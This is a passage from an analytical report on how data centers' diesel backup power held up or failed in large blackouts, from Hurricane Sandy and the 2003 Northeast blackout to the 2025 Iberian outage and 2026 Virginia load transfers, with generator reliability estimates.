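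Problems at the satellite internet service Starlink also fit that reading. Starlink normally connects its Spanish customers through equipment in Spain, and its problems started at 16:11 UTC, according to data from the network analysis company Kentik quoted by DCD. *Lunes Sin Luz*, by Kentik's Madory, lists Starlink among the services that the blackout affected but doesn't link it to a particular building. If the logs were instead in Spanish time, the outage began just under four hours after the grid failed, and Starlink's trouble was probably something else.

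M247 attributed the outage at its Madrid site to a generator that had "failed under load". This matches Hohlfeld's description and Beck Peccoz's remark to the RIPE meeting that the main data centers had stayed up "with one notable exception". All of these accounts probably refer to the same building, though nobody has confirmed it. The different recovery times could mean that staff restored one part of the building before another, or that two sites had problems that afternoon.

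If M247's account is complete, either the site had no working spare generator or the remaining engines couldn't take over the load when the first one stopped. Short monthly tests would be unlikely to find a fault that lets an engine start normally but stops it after several hours.

The generator failure makes one statement in DCD's survey look too confident. Ivo Ivanov, the chief executive of the exchange operator DE-CIX, said that DE-CIX rents space only in data centers with batteries and emergency generators, and that its partners were therefore "100% prepared" for a blackout. Having generators on site was clearly not enough, though DE-CIX may not have had equipment in the affected rooms. Three DE-CIX researchers later contributed to the study that found the failure.

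### Two failures in Lisbon

Published accounts give the times at which two sites in Lisbon lost power. The first is LS2, a data center in the Matinha district where the hosting company WebTuga keeps servers. The grid failed at about 11:30 local time and generators took over, though some of WebTuga's services were briefly unstable during the switch. The site then had no spare generating capacity. At about 15:37 the generators failed, and the servers had no power until the national grid came back, according to WebTuga's *Power Outage in the Iberian Peninsula* (2025).

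LS2 therefore stopped about four hours after the grid did. WebTuga didn't say what broke, but the generators were still out of service when it posted the notice, which suggests mechanical or electrical damage and not just a lack of fuel. According to a later comment, they were repaired. By then WebTuga had started preparing to move its equipment to another company's data center in the city, partly because of the failure.

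The second site is the main Lisbon node of Portugal's research and education network, which FCCN operates. It had no power between 16:13 and 18:05. FCCN had already turned off all nonessential equipment to reduce the load, evidently because its staff were worried about their backup. Public supply did not return until 20:39, so the node had another source of power for about two and a half hours before then. FCCN doesn't say whether it repaired a generator, borrowed one or got more fuel. Its staff were still checking and restoring services the next morning.

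Even with this lighter load, the node went offline after 4 hours and 40 minutes. It would presumably have gone offline sooner with everything switched on, but its normal load and backup capacity are unpublished, so there is no way to tell how much time the staff gained.

### Fuel from employees' cars

Beck Peccoz's talk is the best source on the small data centers, since the speaker came from an exchange whose members run many of them. Small sites went offline during the day, and some generators ran out of fuel. The country had plenty of diesel, but tanker trucks couldn't refill because filling stations had no electricity to pump it, and they couldn't get through because the roads were jammed while traffic lights and trains were out of service.

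One small data center in Madrid was running low on fuel for its only generator, so staff drained more from employees' cars. When grid power returned, they had enough fuel for another 20 minutes.

This works only at a very small scale. At the burn rate used earlier, a generator needs about 270 liters of diesel per megawatt-hour. Forty liters from each of ten diesel cars would run a 100-kilowatt server room for about 15 hours but a 10-megawatt data center for about 9 minutes, so a large site has to get its fuel by truck.

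A public water company's tanker was stuck in traffic until police escorted it to the company's control center. The chief executive of Walhalla, a Spanish data center company, told DCD that coordination between the authorities and electricity suppliers had been "zero". Spain's military emergency unit did supply 2,200 liters of fuel to CSIC, the national research council, according to *Los centros de investigación científica, sin incidencias por el apagón* (Oliveros and Dionis, 2025). That is enough to generate about 8 megawatt-hours, which would run a 1-megawatt site for about eight hours.

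Phones were as much of a problem as roads, because once the mobile networks had failed, a site that needed a delivery had no easy way to order one. ESpanix kept a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless because everyone they might have called was offline. One ESpanix member still had a working link between two of its sites, so staff messaged each other through the routers' management ports. ESpanix has since changed its contingency plan so that a senior executive goes to the data center in a power failure, and staff communicate with customers through the web portal if the phones fail too.

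All of this happened within twelve hours. In Texas the roads were worse, but the phones worked and Digital Realty's supplier had 24 hours to arrive. In Madrid a site with less than half a day of fuel could not realistically expect a delivery. The large sites stayed up mainly because they already had enough diesel in their tanks.

With normal roads, a planned schedule and continuing deliveries, a site can run for much longer. In 2019, ESpanix ran its own Madrid building without grid power for more than three weeks while contractors replaced the connections.

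### The 12-hour fuel rule against what happened

Shreedhar and colleagues use the blackout as an example of a grid failure that outlasts backup power. A data center with only the 12 hours of diesel that Uptime Institute requires, and no deliveries, would have lost power four hours before Spain's grid was fully restored. In Portugal, where the grid was back after 12 hours, that much diesel would have been just enough.

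The four large internet exchanges that Hohlfeld's team studied carried traffic throughout the blackout. In DCD's survey, eight data center companies reported that their Spanish sites had stayed up, though NTT's report rests on staff posts. The two failures with exact times were both in Lisbon and happened within five hours of the start of the blackout.

| Site | Without grid power | What happened | Source |
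|---|---|---|---|
| Occentus, near Valencia | 10 hours 3 minutes | Kept running | Occentus Network |
| Barcelona site used by M247 | Not stated | Kept running, at least 37 hours of fuel left that evening | M247 |
| Small data center in Madrid | Not stated | Kept running, 20 minutes of fuel left | Beck Peccoz |
| Madrid site used by M247 | Not stated | Lost power, probably about 6 hours in | M247 |
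| FCCN's main node, Lisbon | About 9 hours | Lost power after 4 hours 40 minutes, for nearly 2 hours | FCCN |
| LS2, Lisbon | Until the grid returned | Lost power after about 4 hours | WebTuga |

The rule predicts too many failures in Spain for two reasons. It applies the national figure of 16 hours to every site, but the sites with published times had grid power back in less than 12. It also assumes the smallest tank that the standard allows. M247 reported that its Barcelona data center still had at least 37 hours of fuel at 20:57 on the day of the blackout. If the load was steady and no fuel had been delivered, the site started with about 45 to 48 hours, depending on the log's time zone. That is close to Microsoft's stated 48 hours, which is four times the minimum. Equinix's Barcelona site also had well over 12 hours of reserve during a disturbance six months later.

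The rule considers only fuel, so it doesn't account for the failures at LS2 and in the Madrid building, where generators stopped long before the 12 hours were up.

The eight companies' sites survived a power cut that probably lasted between 5 and 12 hours for most of them, which even a site with the bare minimum of fuel should have managed. Their survival therefore doesn't show that Spanish data centers could have run for two days. The rule was meant as a cautious assumption about what operators must have, and it is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a poor estimate of when any particular building will go dark. The Iberian evidence suggests that buildings face two separate risks of going dark, a generator fault that may come at any hour and a fuel limit that most large sites never got near.

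### The supercomputers

Researchers train AI models on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. It has more than 4,400 Nvidia H100 chips, and the 40-billion-parameter language model ALIA-40B was trained on it for more than eight months, according to Vicente (2025), *MareNostrum 5*, a presentation by the center's user support manager. During a standard benchmark, the part of the machine with the AI chips draws 4.1 megawatts and the general-purpose part draws 5.7. With storage, the computing equipment can draw more than 10 megawatts, not counting cooling.

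Oliveros and Dionis, writing for the Spanish science news agency SINC, reported on 1 May that MareNostrum 5 was running without incident and that all its services were available, citing sources at the science ministry. This describes the supercomputer's condition about two days after the blackout and does not show that it ran through the power cut. If it had shut down at 12:33 on the Monday, it could well have been back in service by then.

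MareNostrum 5 may have stopped. The same article reports that some institutes kept their computers on. The national cardiovascular research center in Madrid, for example, said its generators kept its cooling and IT systems running without interruption. The article makes no such claim for MareNostrum 5. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, a machine room of similar size, has no diesel generators. If the Barcelona center made the same choice, its computing nodes would have gone off within seconds or minutes, with perhaps only storage and cooling on backup. This is a guess that only a statement from the center could settle.

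Other Spanish research sites chose which equipment to keep running. The ALBA synchrotron, a particle accelerator near Barcelona that produces intense X-rays, shut down everything except essential systems and ran those from a generator. A high-security biology laboratory at the Carlos III health institute had enough generator fuel for 8 hours, less than the data center minimum, and staff extended that with diesel from a reserve. Most of these institutes gave freezers full of biological samples priority over computing.

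## Which data centers went dark in other blackouts, and what failed?

Five other large power failures between 2003 and 2025 left good evidence about data centers. In four of them, nearly all the commercial operators on record kept their servers running on generators, as most did in Texas and Iberia. The exception is Hurricane Sandy, which flooded lower Manhattan in October 2012. About eight data centers there lost power to some or all of their servers, in at least four cases because seawater or a broken pump had stopped diesel from reaching the generators. Very few operators in any of these events said they had burned all the fuel in their tanks.

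### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, overloaded power lines sagged into trees and switched off. By 4:05 p.m. the failures had spread across southeastern Canada and eight US states. Fifty million people lost power for up to two days, according to *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008).

Two days later, in *But few companies say that they are as fully prepared as Equinix*, Donelan (2003) passed on the first reports about backup power to a mailing list of network operators. AT&T said that 97 of its 100 generators had worked. MCI, another phone company, lost one generator to a burned-out part. Two carrier hotels, buildings where many network companies keep their equipment, had generator trouble, but Donelan doesn't say whether any equipment lost power. Donelan thought this was an excellent result and wrote that even with perfect maintenance and testing, which generators start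 is often a matter of luck.

Equinix had data centers in Newark and Secaucus, New Jersey, each with supply lines from two substations. The second line didn't help because the whole region had lost power. Both sites switched automatically to batteries and then to diesel, according to a New York Times article that Donelan copied into the post.

Online Tech, a hosting company in Michigan, stayed up with one generator, one UPS and one air conditioner, and no spares. Its staff heard the alarms and found out what had happened from CNN's website. This account comes from a marketing piece the company published ten years later, *Michigan Data Centers Were Up & Running* (2013), which doesn't include how long the site ran on its generator. It does show that a site with no redundancy can get through a blackout if its one generator works.

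Large service providers had few problems, according to eWeek's *Tech Services Survive Blackout* (2003), which credited backup systems that companies had installed for the year 2000 or after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Smaller networks did worse. About 2,500 routes, or 2 percent of the total, disappeared from the global routing table. Some disappeared gradually over three hours, which BGPexpert, a website about internet routing, took as a sign that backup power was running out. According to MarkJ's *Major Power Cuts Threaten The Internet* (2003), the data analysis firm Renesys found that many thousands of networks, including those of banks, hospitals and government offices, were offline for hours or days. Much of these networks' equipment was probably in ordinary offices, but routing data can't confirm this.

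### Hurricane Sandy and the basement fuel tanks

Con Edison, New York's electricity utility, cut power to parts of lower Manhattan at about 7 p.m. on 29 October 2012. According to DCD, it did this to protect its own and its customers' equipment from the storm surge. Data centers in the area switched to their generators without much trouble. The surge came ashore at around 9 p.m.

The two worst-hit buildings both had generators on the roof or an upper floor and their main diesel tanks and pumps in the basement. New York had restricted rooftop fuel storage after an early analysis suggested that leaking diesel had helped bring down 7 World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. A later federal investigation found that the diesel was not a significant cause, but the restrictions stayed, according to Data Center Knowledge's *After Sandy* (2012).

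One of the two buildings was 33 Whitehall Street, where the internet provider Datagram had its main data center on the 25th floor. Datagram had redundant fuel tanks and redundant pumps with separate power sources, but the spare equipment was in the same basement, so the water ruined it too. The surge ripped the tanks' bolts out of the concrete, Datagram's chief executive, Alex Reppen, said in DCD's *Reliving Sandy*. A technician removed a valve to improve the flow of fuel, which helped briefly. The site went dark several hours after Con Edison cut the power, taking Gawker, BuzzFeed and other popular websites offline.

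Datagram was down for about four days. It ordered six portable generators, but only one arrived, a 2-megawatt unit that reached the building on the afternoon of Friday 2 November. The owner of another sold it to a higher bidder while it was on its way. DCD reports that the outage ended that Friday, while Data Center Knowledge reports that it ended on Saturday.

The flood had also wrecked the building's electrical riser, the main cable that runs up through the floors, so Datagram had to run a new one up 25 stories. Then the street generator failed because its fuel was dirty. Reppen said vendors were selling heating fuel as generator fuel, and described standing in the street with buckets trying to filter it. Datagram ran on diesel for three months, spending about $10,000 a day on it during November.

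### One building, two outcomes

Two hosting companies, Internap and Peer 1, had data centers at 75 Broad Street, less than 200 yards from Datagram. Both depended on tanks and pumps in a basement that flooded.

Internap's generators were on the mezzanine, with small feeder tanks beside them. A company notice to customers, reposted in Ozols's *Flood affecting US east coast communication facilities?* (2012), estimated that this fuel would last about five to seven hours. Internap's *Sandy update* (2012) explains that the generators ran until the feeder tanks were empty, and then the site lost power. If the estimate was right and dates from soon after the surge, this happened between about 2 and 4 a.m. on Tuesday, seven to nine hours after Con Edison's cut. Internap had power again at 11:20 p.m. that day, after finding a way to feed the generators without the basement. It soon had more than 40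 hours of fuel on site and another truck waiting. The basement still had 15 feet of water on Wednesday afternoon, according to Data Center Knowledge's *New York Data Centers Battle Back from Storm Damage* (2012).

Peer 1 had a much smaller site, of 400 kilowatts, with a generator high up in the building and a small tank next to it that held enough fuel for about six hours. Staff first tried to haul 55-gallon drums up the stairs on hand trucks, but soon gave up. Then they poured the diesel into 5-gallon containers and carried those up 17 flights, as ITPro Today's *Diesel 'Bucket Brigade' Keeps Peer 1 Online at 75 Broad* (2012) describes. Building workers and customers joined in, including people from the web companies Squarespace and Fog Creek, and the carrying went on for 60 hours. Some of the diesel came from a customer's employee, who charged a $25,000 truckload to a personal credit card,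 according to a first-hand account published by Cockroach Labs, a database company.

Peer 1 also cut its power use. Site manager Michael Mazzei turned off the air conditioning and let the rooms warm up, and customers reduced their computing. The site ran on a single generator for 10 days. Mazzei told DCD that one clogged fuel filter would have made the whole effort pointless.

At the burn rate used earlier, generating 400 kilowatts takes about 28 gallons of fuel an hour, or between five and six buckets. Over 60 hours that comes to about 340 buckets, minus whatever the load reduction saved. A 10-megawatt data center would need more than two buckets a minute, day and night, so nobody could keep a large site running this way.

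Accounts differ on whether Peer 1 shut down during Hurricane Sandy. InformationWeek's *Hurricane Sandy Surge Challenges NYC Data Centers* reports that its status notices on Monday night went from reporting no impact to announcing a controlled shutdown within a few hours, and Availability Digest's *Hurricane Sandy* lists it among the companies that had to stop. The site's manager told DCD that it stayed up throughout, and Dice's *How Peer1 Survived Sandy* (2012) reports the same. Most likely, Peer 1 announced a shutdown and then found it could avoid one, and early reports relied on the announcement.

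### Failures in a building with plenty of fuel

111 Eighth Avenue, a huge carrier hotel farther north in Chelsea, had enough diesel on site, and no report mentions flooding there. Several of its data centers had trouble anyway, so the building is a better guide to a deliberate power cut than the flooded ones.

Internap's site in the building ran normally for the first day, and the company expected its fuel to last several more days. On Tuesday night the building's fuel system malfunctioned and the pumps stopped supplying the rooftop generators. The batteries ran down and the servers lost power a little over a day after Con Edison cut the power.

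A generator at an Equinix site in the same building failed early on Wednesday, about 30 hours after the power cut. Several customers lost service, and Equinix restored it within 75 minutes.

On the third day, air began entering the fuel supply of a generator that Equinix ran for itself and for zColo, another colocation company. Equinix shed some of the load to keep the engine from stopping. As a result, zColo lost part of its cooling, and the temperature on its floor rose above 100°F (38°C). Its staff opened windows, brought in fans and shut down some equipment. They also ordered a 2-megawatt mobile generator from Pennsylvania, which arrived the same day. zColo moved its load to batteries while Equinix repaired the engine, and had no downtime that week. The building returned to grid power on Friday.

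The hosting company Atlantic Metro had outages at two other Manhattan sites. Water got into the generator room at 121 Varick Street and damaged the engine beyond repair. At 325 Hudson Street, a fuel pump failed. Staff replaced it on Wednesday and restarted the generator, which then broke down and needed parts. Power was fully back by early Thursday. Christesen (2012), in *Data Centers Affected by Hurricane Sandy*, also reports a generator failure at Cogent's data center in Datagram's building and a power loss at XO Communications in 111 Eighth Avenue, but gives no cause for either.

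### How typical those sites were

Most of the data centers in the news were ones that had trouble. NJTechWeekly's *NJ's Data Centers Came Through Sandy Relatively Unscathed, NJTC Panelists Say* reported that New Jersey data centers generally switched to generators and did not flood.

The best evidence on the wider group is a survey of 131 data center operators across North America in Uptime Institute's *Lessons Learned From Superstorm Sandy*. About a third said the storm had affected them. Almost all those in its path switched to generators, for anywhere from one hour to eight days. About three-quarters of them kept running through the storm and the days after it. The others moved their work to another site or shut down in an orderly way.

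That is a much higher rate of trouble than in Texas or Iberia, and flooding accounts for much of it. In about a quarter of the generator systems, water in fuel tanks, pumps or pipes limited how long they could run. The rate among all data centers may have been even higher, since many respondents belonged to Uptime Institute's network and were probably better prepared than most.

The survey also found less obvious failures. At one site, wind against the exhaust outlet kept hot air from escaping, and the generator overheated, causing an outage. Another site, which had not regularly tested its transfer to generator power, had problems moving its load. One tenant shut down after the building's managers warned that they might have to turn off the generators if the water rose further.

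Many respondents said that a lack of fuel had limited their generators, or that deliveries had come late or not at all because suppliers put hospitals and emergency services first. In FacilitiesNet's *Survey*, a separate poll of its readers, about 30 percent of facility managers in the affected states had a data center that lost outside power. Of those, 65 percent lost it for two days or more and 19 percent for at least a week. A site with 48 hours of diesel would have needed a delivery in most of these cases, unless its load was well below its design load. At 60 Hudson Street, another carrier hotel, zColo's staff stood on the pavement and begged the drivers of fuel trucks bound for other buildings for some of their fuel.

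### Puerto Rico and Louisiana

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and all 1.57 million of the island's electricity customers lost power, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The operator of HUB787, a building that houses a data center and equipment for undersea cables, says it ran on generators for 42 days in a row before grid power returned.

The 42-day figure comes from the operator's own promotional page. If it is right, this is by far the longest generator run in these blackouts by a named data center that stayed up. Datagram ran on diesel for longer after Sandy, but it had first been dark for about four days. A 1-megawatt load would burn about 72,000 gallons of diesel in 42 days, so the site almost certainly took fuel deliveries, though the operator gives no details.

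An ethnographer who has worked alongside technicians in the island's data centers since 2020 reported in Anthropology News that the centers had had no significant downtime in recent years, despite three major hurricanes. One technician said that after Maria the data centers were the only places on the island with power. His family moved in with him, and they lived in the break room for the first few months because floods had cut off the roads to the mountains. The fieldwork began three years after Maria, so the article relies on staff's memories of that storm.

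Less is known about how data centers fared in Hurricane Irma, which struck Florida earlier in September 2017. Donelan (2017), in *Hurricane Irma*, checked the main operators of the roughly 100 large data centers in Florida and southern Georgia and found no posted outages, but couldn't tell how many data centers were on backup power.

Hurricane Ida came ashore in Louisiana on 29 August 2021 and left more than a million customers without power. Two weeks later, about 85 percent of the state's customers had power again, according to EIA (2021). Venyu, a colocation company in Baton Rouge, ran on generators alone for five days, one of its engineers said in Bisnow's *Data Centers Are Surviving Hurricanes*. The company had hired a fuel truck and driver from another state in case the storm knocked out local suppliers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Louisiana Data Centers Rely on Generators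 in Wake of Hurricane Ida*.

EdgeConneX kept its site in Slidell, near New Orleans, on generators until the grid came back on Tuesday. Nobody works there full-time, and the company lost its remote monitoring. Because the mobile network was down and the roads were clogged, it couldn't reach any of its staff in the area for 12 hours and didn't know whether its servers were running. A technician drove to Mississippi to get a signal and report that all was well.

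According to Bisnow's article, none of the region's enterprise data centers had any downtime. The article leaves out the data center in New Orleans City Hall, which caught fire on the Tuesday while the building was running on diesel. The fire was small, but it took down the city's websites, including the one for emergency information. The cause was unknown at the time, but a councilwoman said that people from a generator maker were on site and that "there may have been something up with the generator", according to DCD's *Data center at New Orleans City Hall catches fire*. As in Texas, a city government's own server room went down while the big commercial sites stayed up.

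### The substation fire near Heathrow

A fire at the North Hyde substation in west London cut power to 71,655 customers overnight on 20–21 March 2025 and closed Heathrow Airport. Three large data centers, run by Ark, Virtus and CyrusOne, also lost their supply but kept operating on their generators, according to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* by NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system.

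The local network company began reconnecting customers through other substations just after midnight, and all but two had power again by 12:24 that afternoon. It had asked the data centers to stay disconnected or draw no more than 1 megawatt until a second large transformer was back in service. They stayed on generators longer than they had to, because they decided to wait until the grid could meet their full demand. The report doesn't give their total hours on generators.

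Of all the events in this record, the fire most resembles a deliberate power cut to a few buildings, because a single substation failed while most of the roads, phones and fuel suppliers around it kept working. Staff at these sites didn't have to carry diesel upstairs or wait for a truck from another state. Three sites out of three is a small sample, though, and a 12-hour fuel reserve can cover half a day at normal load.

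Chile lost power across most of the country on 25 February 2025, and internet connections began to recover at about 11 p.m., according to USC ISI, a research institute in California. *Blackout in Chile*, published by LACNIC, the region's internet address registry, reported that more than half of the measuring devices it tracked in the country went offline, but only one of the seven larger, more stable ones did. The larger devices tend to be in data centers or network operators' equipment rooms, so this fits the usual pattern of data centers staying online. No data center operator in Chile seems to have published an account of that day.

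### What failed, and when

The table sorts the outages by what stopped the power, and includes those in Texas and Iberia whose cause is known or likely.

| What failed | Where | When power was lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks, pumps or generator under water | Datagram, Internap at 75 Broad Street, Atlantic Metro at Varick Street (Sandy) | Several hours after the grid cut; not stated for Atlantic Metro | DCD, Internap, Data Center Knowledge |
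| Fuel pumps, with no flood reported | Internap at 111 Eighth Avenue, Atlantic Metro at Hudson Street (Sandy) | A little over a day in; not stated for Atlantic Metro | Data Center Knowledge |
| Generator breakdown | Equinix at 111 Eighth Avenue (Sandy) | About 30 hours in | Data Center Knowledge |
| Generator breakdown | LS2 in Lisbon, M247's site in Madrid (Iberia) | About 4 to 6 hours in | WebTuga, M247 |
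| Overheated generator | One unnamed site (Sandy) | Not stated | Uptime Institute |
| Fire while on generators | New Orleans City Hall (Ida) | About two days in | DCD |
| Switching between grid and generators | Availity's host in Dallas (Uri) | Hours into the rotating cuts | TechTarget |
| No working generator, probably | Austin's city data center (Uri) | Early on the first day | Austin Monitor |
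| Stored fuel used up | Small sites in Spain (Iberia) | Within 12 hours | Beck Peccoz |

Only the small sites in the last row simply ran out of stored fuel. Internap's generators at 75 Broad Street also stopped for lack of diesel, but the company had a large tank in the basement that it couldn't use. If the pumps had stayed dry, the generators would presumably have run for much longer.

Fuel may have been a bigger problem than the table suggests. About a quarter of the generator users in Uptime Institute's survey moved their work or shut down, and some may have done so because they were about to run out of fuel. An operator that shuts its servers down in good order with an hour of diesel left doesn't appear in the news as a failure. The cuts in Iberia and near Heathrow also ended before most tanks could have run dry, so they would have revealed few fuel shortages.

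Fuel deliveries are probably the main reason so few large sites ran out of fuel in the longer blackouts. HUB787 could hardly have run for 42 days on its own tanks. In the FacilitiesNet survey, about two-thirds of the data centers that lost outside power were off the grid for at least 48 hours, which is how long large operators' stored fuel often lasts. Someone who deliberately cut a data center's power might also be able to stop the fuel trucks, and the size of the tank would then matter far more than it did in these storms.

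Flooding matters less for a deliberate power cut, which wouldn't cause it. Excluding the flooded sites, the clearest cases of backup power failing partway through a blackout are the two at 111 Eighth Avenue and the ones in Madrid and Lisbon. All of these failures happened about 4 to 30 hours after the grid went down, when generators were already carrying the load. In at least two of them, the operators repaired the equipment and had the servers running again within about a day. A single such failure would therefore interrupt a computation but might not end it, unless the operator lacked the parts or people to make repairs.

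The next table compares the blackouts themselves. The lengths are for the data centers or their area where a source gives them.

| Event | Length of the grid cut | What happened to data centers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Up to two days | Equinix's two New Jersey sites and Online Tech stayed up; two carrier hotels had generator trouble | *The 2003 Northeast Blackout*, Donelan, Online Tech |
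| Hurricane Sandy, October 2012 | About four days at 111 Eighth Avenue; a week or more for some sites | About eight Manhattan sites lost power, one of them for about four days; three-quarters of surveyed sites on generators rode it out | DCD, FacilitiesNet, Uptime Institute |
| Hurricane Maria, September 2017 | About 42 days at HUB787 | HUB787 stayed up; no significant downtime reported elsewhere | HUB787, Anthropology News |
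| Winter Storm Uri, February 2021 | Up to four days for some customers | Large commercial sites stayed up; at least three other sites lost power | FERC and NERC, DCD, TechTarget |
| Hurricane Ida, August 2021 | About two days in Slidell, five in Baton Rouge | EdgeConneX and Venyu stayed up; New Orleans City Hall went offline after a fire | Data Center Frontier, Bisnow, DCD |
| Substation fire near Heathrow, March 2025 | About half a day | All three large data centers stayed up | NESO |
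| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain; about 9 to 12 at sites with published times | Most large sites stayed up; at least three in Madrid and Lisbon lost power, as did some small ones | Shreedhar and colleagues, Hohlfeld, WebTuga, FCCN |

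## How often does backup power fail to start or stop early?

A well-maintained diesel generator fails to start about once in 100 attempts and breaks down about once every 1,100 hours of running. Data centers have spare generators, so one breakdown rarely stops any servers. Many of the outages that did happen began with a single fault that disabled several generators or kept them all from taking the load.

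### The mass transfers in Virginia

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt power line in Ashburn, Virginia, pulled out of the sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Breakers correctly disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second. The rest of the grid kept working, but within about 90 seconds data centers drawing roughly 3,800 megawatts had switched to backup power. They accounted for more than a fifth of demand in the area served by Dominion, the local utility. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents these preliminary findings by Dominion and PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern US.

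The data centers left the grid without being asked to. PJM called it the largest such event in its history. Two earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, were about 1,500 megawatts each. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) gives about 1,800 megawatts for the February 2025 event and lists two smaller ones.

| Date | Load transferred | When it returned to the grid | Source |
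|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | After hours | Cheerla |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 or 1,800 MW | Not stated | PJM, Cheerla |
| 3 May 2025 | About 540 MW | 15 to 20 minutes | Cheerla |
| 19 June 2025 | About 1,300 MW | Much of it in under a minute | Cheerla |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | Within 30 minutes | Wharton |

The return times indicate how much of the backup equipment each event tested. Load that came back in under a minute had probably stayed on batteries. A site that has switched to generators usually has to run them for at least 20 to 30 minutes before it can reconnect, according to Cheerla, so the sites that came back after about that long probably did start theirs. Only the July 2024 event is known to have kept a large load off the grid for hours, and none of the five events tested whether backup power would last into a second day.

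### Why data centers leave a working grid

Servers can tolerate only a very short dip in voltage, so a UPS continuously measures the incoming supply and switches to its batteries when the voltage falls too far. Each owner chooses the settings and often keeps them private. Cheerla cites guidance that grid planners who don't know a site's settings should assume it will stop drawing grid power if the voltage drops below 70 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds.

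Many data centers also count voltage dips, and a third dip within a minute typically moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand, according to Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS). A single lasting fault on the grid can trigger this switch. Many faults, such as those caused by lightning, clear by themselves, so a utility's breakers automatically reconnect the line a few times. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another dip.

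In July 2024 a failed lightning arrester caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. NERC found that about 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts of load that left the grid did so on the third dip. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of the load.

The first wave of July 2026 looks similar. The breakers at both ends of the line reconnected it several times while the fault was still there, and 2,970 megawatts of load left the grid 24 seconds after the line first opened. Dominion hasn't said how many of the sites that disconnected had equipment that counts voltage dips.

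The second wave, about a minute after the first, had a different cause. The sudden loss of demand had raised the voltage, because the grid still had equipment switched on to support the voltage under a heavy load. The high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. Dominion's automatic controls and operators then lowered the voltage by disconnecting some of the voltage-support equipment. The two waves add up to more than 3,800 megawatts, perhaps because some of the first group had already returned.

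Some owners have changed their settings since the earlier events. According to Cheerla, one version counts a dip only if it lasts longer than a tenth of a second and goes below 85 percent of normal voltage. Dominion cleared each fault in July 2026 within a twentieth of a second, so sites with those settings should have ignored the dips.

Regulators want data centers to stay connected through such disturbances. A Texas rule that took effect on 1 August 2026 requires large electronic loads to tolerate short dips and to return to 90 percent of their previous demand within two seconds. PJM expects national requirements in 2027. These rules would reduce unplanned transfers to backup power, leaving fewer chances to see whether it works. They would make no difference in a power cut, since a data center can't draw power from a dead line.

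### Did any servers stop?

No public report has linked a server outage to the July 2026 transfer. PJM and Dominion mention none, though they would not necessarily know. Falcon Internet (2026), a vendor's blog post, lists cloud failures on 17, 23 and 24 July but none on the 22nd. Outages at the big cloud companies in this area do get noticed. When a cooling failure caused some AWS servers in Northern Virginia to lose power in May 2026, AWS confirmed it by the next morning, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*.

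Savalia describes the July event as thousands of small successes, in which UPS units took the load and the servers kept running. This is plausible, but Savalia cites no site logs, and smaller operators could have had problems that never became public.

Some generators almost certainly failed to start that morning. If 2-megawatt units had supplied the whole 3,800 megawatts, at least 1,900 would have been needed, and at the usual failure rate of about 1%, about 19 of those would not have started. Spare units would have supplied their load.

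The Virginia events were also easier on data centers than a deliberate power cut would be, because the grid was still live. A site whose generators failed to start could go back to the grid before its batteries ran out, which would not be possible in a deliberate cut.

### How often a single generator fails

The best public figures come from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, give three numbers for a well-maintained diesel generator:

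- It is available 99.5 percent of the time. Otherwise it is down for repair or maintenance.
- It fails to start 0.9 to 1.0 percent of the time.
- It runs for 1,100 hours on average before it breaks down. The plausible range is 800 to 2,400 hours.

An average of 1,100 hours means a chance of about 0.09 percent of breaking down in any given hour. Marqusee and Stringer assume that this chance stays constant, which gives a simple formula:

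chance of still running after t hours = availability × (1 − chance of failing to start) × e^(−t ÷ mean hours to failure)

By this formula, one well-maintained generator has about a 97 percent chance of still running after 16 hours, 94 percent after 48 hours and 73 percent after two weeks. An earlier NREL report, *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security* (Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket, 2020), gave 80 percent for two weeks. The later figure is lower, presumably because its data include a commercial fleet whose engines broke down more often. AT&T reported that 97 of its 100 generators worked in the 2003 blackout, about what the formula predicts.

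Poor maintenance makes generators much less reliable. A study of 147 poorly maintained generators in Hong Kong found that they averaged only 61 running hours to failure and that 1.65 percent of starts failed. At that rate, a generator will more likely than not fail within two days of running. None of the data sets is a sample of data centers, but a large operator with full-time engineers should be much closer to the well-maintained figure.

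Published reliability figures can be misleading if they are based on calendar time rather than running time. In a US Army database that the main industry figures draw on, the average generator fails once in about 31,500 hours, or three and a half years. But a backup generator is switched off for nearly all of that time, so the figure is little help in estimating how long it would run in a blackout. Marqusee and Jenket made a similar argument in *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, the paper behind much of the NREL work.

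Routine tests at a single site also run too few hours to show how often a generator breaks down. Microsoft runs its generators for less than three hours a year. At that rate, an engine that breaks down once in 1,100 running hours would fail during a test about once in 370 years.

### Ten generators out of eleven

Suppose a data center needs ten generators to carry its design load and has eleven, which is N+1. A rate of 0.0025 failures per hour gives each generator a 96.1 percent chance of lasting 16 hours. If failures are independent and nobody repairs anything, the sum is:

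- chance that all eleven last: 0.961^11 = 64.4 percent
- chance that exactly one fails: 11 × 0.961^10 × 0.039 = 28.9 percent
- chance that at least ten last: 93.3 percent

Over 48 hours, each generator's chance of lasting falls to 88.7 percent, and the chance that at least ten last falls to 64.2 percent. At these rates, more than a third of such sites would be short of power by the end of the second day.

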